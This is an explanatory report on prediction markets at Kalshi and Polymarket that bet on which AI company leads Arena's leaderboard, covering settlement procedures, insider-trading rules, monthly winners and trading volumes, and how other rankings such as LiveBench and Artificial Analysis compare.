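Kalshi itself decides who has won. This takes from one hour to more than twelve, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. Traders can submit a "Request to Settle", but DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* describes this as only a suggestion. Kalshi can refer an unclear case to its Outcome Review Committee before paying anyone. The committee has 24 hours to decide, and its decision is final.

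Polymarket leaves the decision to its users and to UMA, a blockchain system for settling questions of fact. Polymarket describes the procedure:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750.
2. Other people have two hours to dispute it by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, the market resolves, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. After a dispute, someone makes a second proposal. If nobody disputes that one, it stands.
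4. A second dispute leads to a debate of 24 to 48 hours, followed by a vote among people who own UMA's tokens. The vote takes about 48 hours.

A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. Someone who proposes the wrong outcome, or proposes too early, loses the whole $750 bond. That should discourage careless proposals, but it is a small loss for a trader with tens of thousands of dollars at stake. Polymarket can also publish a clarification while people are still trading, but it isn't allowed to change the basic intent of the question.

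The two procedures produced different results after the Super Bowl in February 2026. Traders had bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the half-time show, and she danced on stage without a microphone. Polymarket's market resolved to Yes. Kalshi decided that its rules did not settle the matter and paid out at the last traded price, 26 cents for each Yes contract and 74 cents for each No contract. The law firm Steptoe reports that one trader who had bet on Yes then complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700.

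Token holders have also had to vote on large markets. In December 2025 they were deciding whether a limited launch of Polymarket's American site counted as going "live", a question on which traders had bet more than $59 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).

A leaderboard leaves less room for this kind of argument than words such as "perform" or "live", because anyone can look up a rank. The closest documented case among the AI ranking markets is the March 2024 tie, which Kalshi handled with its clarification and without a formal dispute. But Kalshi's terms still name LMSYS, the group that started the leaderboard, as the source, and they refer to a ranking column that Arena has replaced. If the top two scores were equal on 31 December, traders could dispute how those terms apply.

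### Who may not trade

The rules of Kalshi's year-end contract bar two groups from trading it. The first is people "employed by any of the Source Agencies", the organisations whose data decides the outcome. Here, that should mean Arena's staff, who can see votes and scores before the public does. The second is people who hold "any material, non-public information on the Underlying", which in this contract is the leaderboard.

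Kalshi's general *Insider Trading Prohibitions* extends the ban to decision-makers and anyone with direct or indirect influence on the event. The January 2025 rulebook applies this "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Taken literally, that includes anyone who votes on Arena, since each vote moves the scores a little. Kalshi has no obvious way to enforce such a broad rule, but the rule would clearly cover a trader who organised a campaign of votes for one model.

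The ban on trading by employees of the data source covers Arena's staff but not a Google engineer. The engineer would still break the rules by trading on the private Arena rating of an unreleased Gemini model. Someone who worked on that model may also have influence over the result. For an earlier contract on GPT-5, Kalshi named OpenAI as the source, which barred all of OpenAI's employees from trading.

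In February 2026 Kalshi punished a trader, Artem Kaptur, under this rule in a case unrelated to AI. Kaptur had bet on contracts about the YouTube channel MrBeast. According to Kalshi's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2026), its disciplinary committee found that he worked for or had legal ties to the source and had used inside information. Kalshi suspended him for two years and ordered him to give up his $5,397.58 profit and pay a $15,000 penalty.

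Kalshi also plans to identify potential insiders before they trade by collecting employment details in markets it considers vulnerable, according to Finance Magnates' *Kalshi Moves to Screen Potential Insiders Before Trades Are Placed*. Kalshi's example was a bet on whether OpenAI or Anthropic would go public first. In the named-model contracts, Kalshi can also demand information from anyone whose position in one model exceeds $25,000 and order that person to reduce the position.

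Polymarket changed its insider-trading rules in 2026, according to Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026). Members of Congress, including Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Ritchie Torres, have proposed laws with similar bans. These would keep people out of markets where they have a conflict of interest or inside information.

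## Which companies have won

Google and Anthropic have won nearly all of Polymarket's month-end markets. The only other known winner is Elon Musk's company xAI, which won once, in February 2025.

In the table below, the winners and volumes from August 2025 on come from DeFi Rate, which collected them from the two exchanges' data feeds. The model listed is the one Kalshi paid out on, if there was one. The earlier rows come mostly from tracker pages for single contracts, so each volume there covers only the contract in brackets.

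| Month-end | Winner | Winning model | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | Google | A Gemini model | $0.24m (OpenAI) | – |
| Jan 2025 | Google | A Gemini model | $0.29m ("another company") | – |
| Feb 2025 | xAI | A Grok model | $1.3m (xAI) | – |
| Mar 2025 | Google | A Gemini model | $0.94m (Google) | – |
| Apr 2025 | Probably Google | – | – | – |
| May 2025 | Google | Probably Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.0m (Google) | – |
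| Jun 2025 | Probably Google | – | – | – |
| Jul 2025 | Probably Google | – | – | – |
| Aug 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $7.5m | $0.29m |
| Sep 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $2.9m | $0.09m |
| Oct 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4.7m | $0.28m |
| Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | $7.5m | $0.81m |
| Dec 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | $36.3m | $0.47m |
| Jan 2026 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | $29.0m | $1.54m |
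| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | $22.5m | $3.23m |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | $16.2m | $0.56m |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | $21.1m | $1.41m |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | $11.9m | $0.90m |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | $22.3m | $0.06m |
| Jul 2026 | Anthropic | Probably Claude Opus 5 | $8.2m | $1.69m |
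| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 (max) | $3.3m | $0.16m |
| Sep 2026 | Anthropic | Probably Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.2m | $0.25m |
| Oct 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon or Argon | $4.2m | $0.10m |

In each of the 12 months when one of Kalshi's listed models won, the company that made it also won on Polymarket. For the three months when none of them won, the table's models are guesses based on when new models reached the leaderboard. For example, Arena added two versions of Claude Opus 5 on 27 July 2026, four days before that month's check.

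DeFi Rate's results stop at October, but Google very probably won November 2026 as well. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Google held the top three places on Arena's text leaderboard on 22 November, and traders gave it a 97% chance of winning two days later. The counts below exclude November.

### What the volumes mean

Over the 15 months from August 2025, Polymarket's markets had a total volume of about $202 million and Kalshi's about $12 million. The December 2025 market was the largest, probably because it was also the year-end market and had been open since at least early January.

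A large trading volume does not mean the race was close. In the December 2025 market, Microsoft's contract had the most trading, at $8.7 million, compared with $4.2 million for Google's, according to PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* Tencent's contract reached $4.1 million, although every December price recorded for it in Polyguana's *Will Tencent have the top AI model on December 31?* is 0.05 cents. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* shows $2.7 million in trading on the French company Mistral in the November market and $833,000 on Google.

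The counting method may explain part of this. DeFi Rate counts each Kalshi contract at its face value of $1. If Polymarket's figures work the same way, buying 1,000 contracts at 0.1 cents each costs $1 but adds $1,000 to the volume. The person on the other side puts up $999 to earn $1, which is more like collecting interest than betting.

The trackers' totals also differ. PolymarketScan's total for December 2025 is $31.1 million, about $5 million less than DeFi Rate's. For the contract on whether Google would have the top AI model on May 31, 2025, Orrery lists $1.0 million and Struct lists $2 million. One possible reason is that Struct counts both sides of each trade.

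### The months before August 2025

OpenAI's contract in the December 2024 market was trading at 0.1 cents when it closed, according to Struct, so OpenAI lost. The alphabetical tie-break would have favoured ChatGPT, so another company's model must have scored higher.

Manifold's *Until what date will an Google model hold the top position* resolved to 1 February 2025, which required a Google model to be on top on that date and for the whole month before. This implies that Google was on top at the January check and almost certainly won on 31 December, one day before that period began.

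Kalshi's traders may have fared worse that New Year. According to Manifold, Google and OpenAI were tied for first by rank about a week into January. Polymarket used scores, so Google could still win there. But if the two were already tied on 31 December, everyone who had bet on a company at Kalshi lost under its old tie rule.

In January 2025 traders could also bet on a company other than Google, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. Mousterou pointed out that this contract covered Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and called them probable future leaders. The contract's price had fallen to 0.1 cents at the end, according to Struct's *Will another model be the top AI model on January 31*, and no Chinese company has won since in any month with a known result.

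xAI won the February market, and its contract resolved to Yes (Orrery, *Will xAI have the top AI model on February 28?*). Google had retaken the lead by the end of March, when its contract traded at 99.9 cents (Struct, *Will Google have the top AI model on March 31*).

Google probably won in April, June and July too, but the evidence is indirect:

- **April:** Struct's *Will Company D have the top AI model on April 30* confirms that there was a market, but covers only an untraded placeholder contract. Google had won in March and was in first place again on 27 May.
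- **June:** Google's best model was 53 points ahead of OpenAI's on 12 June, according to Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automatic copy of Arena's rankings.
- **July:** The newsletter Generative AI describes a Polymarket chart on which Google was near 98% late in the month, after a brief spike for xAI.

### How often the winner changed

From August 2025 to October 2026, the winner changed twice, from Google to Anthropic in February 2026 and back to Google in October. Someone who always predicted that the previous month's winner would win again would have been right 12 times out of 14.

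Going back to December 2024 adds two more changes, both due to xAI's single win. The success rate then depends on how one treats the three doubtful months:

| Period | Steps | Changes | Last month's winner won again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 – Oct 2026 | 14 | 2 | 12 (86%) |
| Dec 2024 – Oct 2026, with Google as winner in the doubtful months | 22 | 4 | 18 (82%) |
| Dec 2024 – Oct 2026, without steps into or out of the doubtful months | 17 | 4 | 13 (76%) |

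In the worst case, Google lost all three doubtful months, and June and July had different winners. The winner would then have changed nine times, and the rule would have been right in 13 of 22 steps, or 59%. The evidence for June and July makes this case very unlikely.

Predicting that the same *model* would win again would have been right much less often, in only seven of the 14 steps since August 2025, or eight if July's winner was the version of Claude Opus 5 that also won in August. Companies often kept the lead with a newer model, as Google did when Gemini 3 Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro in November 2025.

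Newer models did not always score higher. The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.6 joined the leaderboard on 9 February 2026 and was still winning in June, even though Arena had by then added Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

### Leads between the checks

The lead on Arena changed at least as often as these counts show, and may have changed more often, because a company can take first place on the 3rd of a month and lose it on the 25th without winning a month-end market.

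xAI's lead in early 2025 was fairly short. Polymarket ran a side market on whether xAI would stay first without a break from 18 February to 31 March, and Struct's *Will Grok remain the #1 model through March 31* shows Yes at 0.1 cents by the end. Ties did not count against xAI, so a rival must have overtaken it within six weeks. Had that happened before the end of February, xAI would not appear in the table at all.

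xAI may have held an even shorter lead in November 2025. Arena added xAI's Grok 4.1 to the text leaderboard on 17 November and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. If Grok 4.1 went straight to first place, it may have stayed there for only a day. The monthly results would be the same either way, because Google won both October and November.

The timing of a new model may have decided a market in autumn 2026. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took first place with 1,509 points on 27 September and that Gemini 4 Argon overtook it four days later with 1,525. Arena's changelog lists the two models as added to the leaderboard slightly earlier, on 25 and 30 September.

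Anthropic won Polymarket's $4.2 million market for September. Polymarket's check was at noon Eastern time on 30 September, and Arena added Argon later that day, most likely a few hours after the check. If Arena had added it a day earlier, Google would probably have won, and Anthropic's run would have been seven months instead of eight.

Opus 5.5 led for less than a week, but Anthropic had probably been leading for much longer, since it had won August with Claude Opus 5. Similarly, Google kept first place at the end of October when Gemini 4 Carbon passed Argon, another Google model, by 3 points.

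The margins between companies have varied more than the list of winners suggests. The table uses scores from 杨, Cherry Studio and the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2025). The last column applies Arena's formula to each lead.

| Date | Leader | Best rival | Lead | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2025 | Google, 1,446 | OpenAI, 1,435 | 11 points | 51.6% |
| 12 June 2025 | Google, 1,478 | OpenAI, 1,425 | 53 points | 57.6% |
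| About 1 October 2026 | Google, 1,525 | Anthropic, 1,509 | 16 points | 52.3% |
| 22 November 2026 | Google, 1,528 | Meta, 1,512 | 16 points | 52.3% |

Google's lead grew almost fivefold in 16 days in 2025, but this didn't affect the payout because Google would have won with either margin. With a lead of 16 points, voters would still prefer the second company's model nearly 48% of the time.

On the leaderboard that LMSYS founded, Carbon scored 1,528 in the default view, which has style control on. The contracts use the view with style control off, so the 2026 margins may differ slightly from the ones that mattered to traders.

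Only the October 2026 row falls at a change of leader. Arena has published its full leaderboard history, with and without style control, so anyone could look up the margins at the other three changes and which company was ahead at the end of April, June and July 2025.

### OpenAI's missing wins

OpenAI won none of the 15 markets from August 2025 to October 2026, nor any earlier one with a known result. This is surprising given its reputation. Bergen and Purnell (2025) wrote in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’* that analysts and technologists had been describing Google as behind in AI since OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Their article came out on 25 November 2025, five days before Google won at least its fourth month in a row.

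Arena's text leaderboard gained GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 in those 15 months, so a lack of new models was not the reason. Some had little time to affect that month's result, such as GPT-5.6, which arrived on the day of the July 2026 check. But GPT-5.4 joined on 5 March 2026, more than three weeks before the March check, and Anthropic still won.

OpenAI seems to have come closest to winning in early 2025. It shared first place with Google on rank in January. The day before the February check, traders still gave it a 15.5% chance of winning, according to Polyguana's *Will OpenAI have the top AI model on February 28?* In late May it was 11 points behind.

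OpenAI may also have led between the month-end dates when markets resolved. GPT-5 joined the leaderboard on 7 August 2025, so it could have ranked first for three weeks, but holders of OpenAI's August contract would have been paid nothing if it lost the lead before the end of the month.

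## Whether another ranking would name another winner

OpenAI won a Polymarket market on the best AI model for coding at the end of December 2025. The market paid out on the company with the highest "coding average" on the test site LiveBench. Accrue's *Which company will have the best AI model for coding* puts its volume at $4.4 million. Polymarket checked LiveBench at noon Eastern time on 31 December, when it also checked Arena for its main market, which Google won.

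### Who led on the same dates

Several organisations rank AI models, and on most dates they have had different companies in first place:

| Date | Arena text, style control off | Arena text, style control on | Coding and agent rankings | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Dec 2025 | Google | Google | OpenAI (LiveBench) | OpenAI (in January) |
| 31 Mar 2026 | Anthropic | Very likely Anthropic | Very likely OpenAI (LiveBench) | – |
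| August 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic (LiveBench, Arena front-end) | – |
| Late Oct 2026 | Google | Google | Anthropic (Artificial Analysis coding) | Google |
| Late Nov 2026 | Very likely Google | Google | Anthropic (Arena front-end and agent) | Anthropic or OpenAI |

In March 2026, traders favored different companies in two markets that used different rankings to decide which company had the best model on 31 March. On 18 March, they gave OpenAI a 90% chance of winning the LiveBench coding market and Anthropic 7%, according to PredictMarketCap's *Which company will have the best AI model for coding* (2026). On 24 March, they gave Anthropic a 97% chance of winning the Arena market, which it won. In the last coding trades listed in Struct's *Will Anthropic have the best AI model for coding on March 31*, a No on Anthropic cost 99.9 cents, so traders were nearly certain it would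 lose that market.

August was the only date in the table when the same company led both Arena's text board and coding. 吳 reports that in the week to 2 August, Claude Fable 5 was first on Arena's text board and Claude Opus 5 was first on its front-end board, which ranks models on building web pages and interfaces. Fable 5 also led LiveBench's coding table later that month.

By late October Google was ahead overall. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Google's Carbon 59 points on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, Carbon came second with 59 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 62.

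Google's overall lead on the Intelligence Index lasted less than a month. In November, Artificial Analysis placed Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Google still held the top three places on Arena's text board on 22 November, with scores of 1,527, 1,520 and 1,513, according to 吳. Those scores have style control on. DeFi Rate's scores from two days later probably have it off, but Google's models are in the same order.

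### Why the leaders differ

The rankings measure different things. Arena's text board measures which of two chat answers its visitors prefer, and its front-end board uses the same kind of vote for web development. Arena's agent board covers longer tasks in which a model uses tools. It gives each model a "net improvement" percentage and lists how often tasks succeeded and how users' praise compared with their complaints. LiveBench's coding average comes from tasks in which a model writes new code or completes existing code, not from votes. The Artificial Analysis index combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, science, coding and office work.

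Chance alone can't explain the split in November. On the text board, Carbon led Fable 5.2 by 24 points, so Arena's formula would give Carbon about 53% of the votes between them. On the front-end board, Fable 5.2 led Carbon by 55 points, which corresponds to 58% of the votes. The two models' confidence intervals did not overlap on either board. On the agent board, Fable 5.2 scored 27.4%, plus or minus 3 points, and no other model reached 20%. 杨 ranks Neon second on that board and 吳 ranks it third, but both rank Fable 5.2 first.

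The winner in an index that combines several tests also depends on the weight given to each test. Suppose one model scores 70 in reasoning and 50 in coding, and another scores 60 and 58. With equal weights, the first model wins by 60 to 59. If coding counts for 60% of the total, the second wins by 58.8 to 58. Carbon had the top score in only four of the nine tests in the October index. On a test of office work called AA-Briefcase, it was behind Grok 4.7 from xAI, Muse Wonder from Meta and Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot.

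Rankings can also name different winners because they add new models at different times. Fable 5.2 led the front-end and agent boards in the week to 15 November, as 吳 reports, but it did not appear on the text board until the following week. A company's new model can therefore lead some rankings before it has a score in the one a market uses.

### Style control on and off

Polymarket has run pairs of month-end markets that differ almost only in whether style control is on. Both use Arena's text leaderboard at noon on the same day. The main market uses the ranking with style control off.

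| Month-end | Winner with it off | Volume | Winner with it on | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2025 | Google | $2.9m | Google | $0.30m |
| Nov 2025 | Google | $7.5m | Google | $0.92m |
| Dec 2025 | Google | $36.3m | Google | $2.4m |
| Jan 2026 | Google | $29.0m | Google | $1.1m |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5m | Anthropic | $0.85m |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | $16.2m | Very likely Anthropic | $0.98m |

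The figures with style control on come from the tracker Accrue, in *Which company has top AI model end of September?*, *Which company has top AI model end of November?*, *Which company has top AI model end of December?* and *Which company has the top AI model end of January?*.

The February pair is the most informative because Anthropic had just overtaken Google. It won with style control on too, according to Accrue's *Which company has the #1 AI model end of February?*, so its answers' length and formatting can't have been the only reason for the change of leader. For March, the evidence is a late price instead of a result. Anthropic stood at 97.8% in Accrue's *Which company has the top AI model end of March?* and at 99.5% in the main market, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?*

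The two versions produced the same winner in all five confirmed pairs, and very probably did in March too. Six matches is a small sample. If the versions had a 39% chance of producing different winners each month, and the months were independent, six matches in a row would happen about 5% of the time. The months are also not independent, since four of the six fell within Google's long lead.

Another reason for the matches is that the leading company often has several models near the top, so style control can reorder them without changing which company wins. In the week to 12 July 2026, Anthropic had the top five models on the text board, according to 吳. A different company would have won only if style control had moved one of its models past all five. Style control has changed the leading company before, as with Google's Gemini Exp-1114 in 2024.

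In spring 2026 traders gave Anthropic a lower chance in the versions with style control on:

- **April:** Anthropic was at 75.5% around 23 April in *Will Anthropic have the #1 AI model at the end of April*. About three days later, it was at 91 cents in the main market, according to Orrery's *Will any AI model reach 1600 Coding Arena Score by December 31*.
- **May:** It was at 90% around 18 May in Polymarket's *Which company has the #1 AI model end of May?* and at 97% in the main market about two days later, according to Struct's *Will the next Google Gemini model added to the Arena leaderboard debut*.
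- **June:** It was at 74% in early June in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* and at 92% in the main market about a week later, according to Struct.

Some of the difference is due to the dates, because a favourite's price tends to rise as the deadline approaches. In April the main-market price had also just risen 5 points. Thin trading may explain another part. Only $36,000 had been traded on Anthropic's June contract with style control on, so a price that was too low might have lasted a while.

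Anthropic's lead with style control on was also small. On 12 May its best model had 1,502 points and Google's had 1,490, according to *Will Anthropic have the #1 AI model at the end of May*. With a 12-point lead, voters would choose Anthropic's model over Google's about 52% of the time, and one good release could have put Google ahead.

### Betting on LiveBench

Kalshi's year-end coding market for 2026 resolves to the company with the highest LiveBench coding average on 31 December. Anthropic was at 62% around June, with OpenAI at 31% and Google at 6%, according to Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*. On 27 August, Anthropic's contract was still near 60 cents.

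商傳媒 compared that price with forecasts from a panel of what it describes as eight experts. The panel's median forecast was 36.7% for OpenAI and 35.0% for Anthropic. If the panel was right, a No share on Anthropic bought at about 40 cents had a 65% chance of paying $1, for an average profit of 25 cents before fees.

The leaderboard that day supported the traders. Claude Fable 5 was first with 85.99 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was second with 83.94. But OpenAI had four of the top six models and four months left to release another. It had not yet released a GPT-5.6 model under Codex, its brand for coding models, and seven of the eight panellists thought this was the factor most likely to change the result. An older Codex model, GPT-5.2 Codex, was 0.32 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

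New safety classifiers may also have lowered Fable 5's score. Anthropic had to suspend the model in June because of American export controls, three days after announcing it. It returned on 1 July with the classifiers, which sometimes mistake ordinary coding requests for dangerous ones. Some experts thought the score of 85.99 already reflected those mistakes.

Google did much worse here than on Arena. Its Gemini 3.7 Flash ranked 16th with 78.89 points, though Google is the only company besides Anthropic and OpenAI that has ever led this table.

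The panel gave a 9.5% chance to companies that Kalshi had not listed. One of them, Abacus.AI, was in fifth place with Smaug-Agentic, which it had made by training Moonshot's Kimi K3 further. Smaug-Agentic had 82.47 points and Kimi K3 had 81.45. The choice of ranking also affects which companies can win, since Arena's October rules admit only models that companies have built themselves and would probably keep a model like Smaug-Agentic off its leaderboard.

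### A vote among three leaderboards

In January 2026, a small Manifold market, *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* (2026), used three rankings to decide the winner: Arena, the Artificial Analysis index, and LM Council, which compares models on more than 20 benchmarks. If the three disagreed, the company that ranked first most often would win.

OpenAI was at 51%, Google at 21% and Anthropic at 13%. Google led Arena's text board at the time and went on to win Polymarket's January market. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index. LM Council's comparison also relies on benchmarks, so a model that did well on one had a good chance of doing well on the other. If both ranked the same model first, it could win even if Arena ranked another model first.

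The 51% deserves very little weight as a forecast. The market appears to have had six traders and Ṁ178 of trading in Manifold's play money, and Manifold gives every new user Ṁ1,000, so one person could have moved the price a long way.

The rules also did not cover the case where the three sources had three different leaders. This was quite possible in January, because individual benchmarks had different winners. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by 80.9% to 80.0%. GPT-5.2 was far ahead on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, by 52.9% to 37.6%.

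### Arena as the yardstick

Arena has some clear advantages for settling bets. Anyone can look up the ranking at noon on the last day of the month, and Arena adds new models quickly. Three joined the text board in the week to 22 November.

Arena's method has changed many times, but it still ranks models by comparing their answers. Indexes built from benchmarks can change more abruptly. In January 2026 the Artificial Analysis index had four equally weighted parts, for agents, coding, science and general ability. On 27 October the company replaced the current version with version 5, which added two benchmarks and upgraded three. For a month-end contract based on the index, the method of ranking models would have changed four days before the deadline.

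Arena is also difficult to train for directly. Its visitors keep typing new prompts, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak or memorise. To guard against this, LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions, and Artificial Analysis now builds most of its index on private datasets, which outsiders can't check. A developer can still train a model to please Arena's visitors, as the experiment by Singh and colleagues showed, but that is harder than memorising answers.

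The main objection to Arena is that it measures users' preferences. 吳's weekly tables carry a warning that the votes are subjective and are not an absolute test of ability. A visitor who asks about an unfamiliar subject may not notice that an answer is wrong. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. The October results were 11% for Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting. Carbon also led Opus 5.5 on Arena's text board, but the lead was equivalent to winning only about 53% of votes between the two, and a reader couldn't tell from it how much they differ in reliability.

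The text board also separates the best models poorly. On 22 November, the first and tenth models were 26 points apart, compared with 81 on the front-end board. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on the leaderboard since February, scored 1,503, the same as Claude Fable 5.1 and the newly added Claude Fable 5.2. Judged by the text board alone, Anthropic had made no progress in nine months. On the front-end board a week earlier, Fable 5.2 was 96 points ahead of Fable 5.1, enough to win 63% of votes between the two. The text board may separate models poorly because the older ones already answer most everyday questions well, which leaves little for a better model to improve.

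These weaknesses matter much less to a trader than to someone who wants to know which company is ahead in AI. A bet needs a definite result that both sides can check, and Arena provides one even when the leader is barely better. A price of 97% for Google is a forecast of that result, and a reader can learn almost nothing from it about which company has the best model for writing software or working through a long task alone.

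### Conclusions that hold under every ranking

Rankings other than Arena's text board also change leader. On LiveBench's coding table, OpenAI led in December 2025 and Anthropic led in August 2026. OpenAI led the Artificial Analysis index in January and Google led it in October, but Google had lost first place by late November. Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped Arena's front-end board in the week to 19 July, according to 吳, but had fallen to second, behind Claude Opus 5, by 2 August.

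The leader is Google, Anthropic or OpenAI on every date in the table of rankings above, but not on every specialised board. Kimi K3's week in first place is an exception, and a market on front-end coding that resolved in mid-July would have paid people who had bet on a Chinese company.

In late November 2026, Google and Anthropic each had a model in the top five on Arena's text, front-end and agent boards, and in the top three on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's position varied far more. Its GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the top two models on the Artificial Analysis index, but fifth on Arena's front-end board and seventh on its agent board. OpenAI had no model in the top ten on Arena's text board, which is used to settle most of the bets.

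## What moves the prices

For most of the year, prices in a year-end market depend on guesses about what each company will release and when, as well as on the current leaderboard. Google won the December 2025 market with Gemini 3 Pro, which came out six weeks before the deadline. Kalshi had opened its own year-end market a year earlier, so its first traders were betting on a model that did not yet exist.

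### The 2025 year-end market

When Kalshi's market opened in November 2024, traders broadly agreed that OpenAI would win, according to The Deep View. The March and November 2025 prices in the table below are also from The Deep View. A Manifold user noted the January prices at the time, and the August prices come from blocmates' *59% of Kalshi Traders Bet Gemini Will Outshine ChatGPT and Grok* (2025).

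| Date | Exchange | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Kalshi | – | Favourite | – |
| About 7 January 2025 | Polymarket | 36% | 33% | – |
| March 2025 | Kalshi | Below 35% | Below 35% | 35% |
| A few days before 19 August | Kalshi | Nearly 50% | 25.4% | 18.8% |
| 19 August 2025 | Kalshi | 59% | 19% | 13% |
| Soon after Gemini 3 | Kalshi | Over 91% | – | – |

The favourite on Kalshi changed at least twice, from OpenAI to xAI and later to Google. xAI became the favourite after it released Grok 3 and won the February month-end market. Grok's year-end price rose to 35% and stayed there for about two weeks in March. Even then, traders thought xAI would probably not lead in December.

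xAI followed Grok 3 with a research tool called DeeperSearch and an image editor, but Grok's price fell behind Gemini's anyway. Neither product could do much for a ranking of text answers, and Google had retaken first place on Arena by the end of March. For the rest of the year, Grok's price moved roughly in step with ChatGPT's.

DeepSeek had a similar rise and fall. After the Chinese company released its R1 model, traders put the chance of a Chinese model taking first place at more than 40%. By late December it was about 2%.

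Google was the clear favourite by August. The poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-5, which blocmates mentions, explains this better than the new Gemini features it partly credits, such as a storybook mode and temporary chats. Those features would hardly win votes on Arena. One trader with a lot of money can affect a price more than a hundred with very little, so blocmates makes a common mistake when it describes Google's price as the share of participants who were betting on Gemini.

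### The launch of GPT-5

Traders bet on GPT-5's release date before they could judge the model. In early August 2025, Polymarket's traders gave OpenAI a 75% chance of releasing GPT-5 by August 10, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. The price had risen after press leaks and remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a podcast and on X. OpenAI released the model on August 7.

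That afternoon, Goldman asked in *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* (2025) whether OpenAI could regain the lead and how long it could keep it. People betting on August had to forecast only the next three and a half weeks, while those betting on December also had to guess what Google, xAI and Anthropic would release in the meantime.

GPT-5 joined Arena's leaderboard on its launch day, but some traders misread the rankings, which seemed to favour it. Raab (2025) reports in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* that Foster McCoy, a day trader, noticed the mistake and put $4,500 on Gemini in Kalshi's August market. He made $10,000 in a few hours, selling as other traders came round to his view.

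McCoy paid at most about 31 cents for each Gemini contract. A contract can never be worth more than $1, so he needed at least 14,500 of them to turn $4,500 into $14,500. He probably paid less than 31 cents, since he sold before the result was certain. On Polymarket, at least one trader paid an average of 39 cents for Yes contracts on OpenAI in the same month's market, according to Accrue. Google won in August, so those contracts ended up worthless.

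The confusion may have been about style control. Polymarket's August market used the leaderboard with style control off, according to the rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, but visitors to Arena may have seen the version with it on. Although the market attracted 3,467 comments, a trader who read the rules carefully could still find a very cheap contract.

### The 2026 year-end market

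The 2026 prices come from several trackers. Octagon AI (2026), which publishes machine-written reports on Kalshi's markets, covers the first weeks of the year, and a later Octagon AI report covers early April. The March prices are from PredictMarketCap, and the May prices are from Prediction Hunt's *Best AI at the end of 2026?*. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December 2026?* gives Polymarket's prices for 29 July.

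| Date in 2026 | Exchange | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Kalshi | 21% | 48% | 14% | 19% |
| 24 March | Kalshi | 48% | 26% | 14% | 11% |
| Early April | Kalshi | 41% | 29% | 20% | 14% |
| About mid-May | Kalshi | 58% | 18% | 17% | 6% |
| 29 July | Polymarket | About 74% or less | 12% | 9% | 3% |

The July figure for Anthropic is an estimate. Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek together stood at 26%, which left about 74% for Anthropic and everyone else.

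Google was the early favourite. Its contract started at 55% and moved between 43% and 64% in the weeks up to early February, while Claude was at 4% before 8 January. By late March, Anthropic had replaced Google as the favourite, and its lead grew over the next four months.

Then the order probably changed again. Gemini 4 Argon took first place on Arena around the start of October, and by the middle of the month traders gave Google a 70% chance of winning the October market. On 24 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Kalshi's market on which *model* would be on top at the end of December, according to DeFi Rate. Polymarket traders also gave Google a 97.25% chance of winning the November market. The bet looked much better by then for anyone who had bought Google at 12 cents in late July, although a rival still had five weeks to overtake it.

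### Claude Opus 4.6

The biggest recorded one-day jump came after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. A second report from Octagon AI (2026) covers a Kalshi contract that would pay if Anthropic ranked first at any time during the year. The contract's price rose from 43% to 85% on 6 February. Kalshi resolved it to Yes the next day, so traders had made most of the adjustment before the official result.

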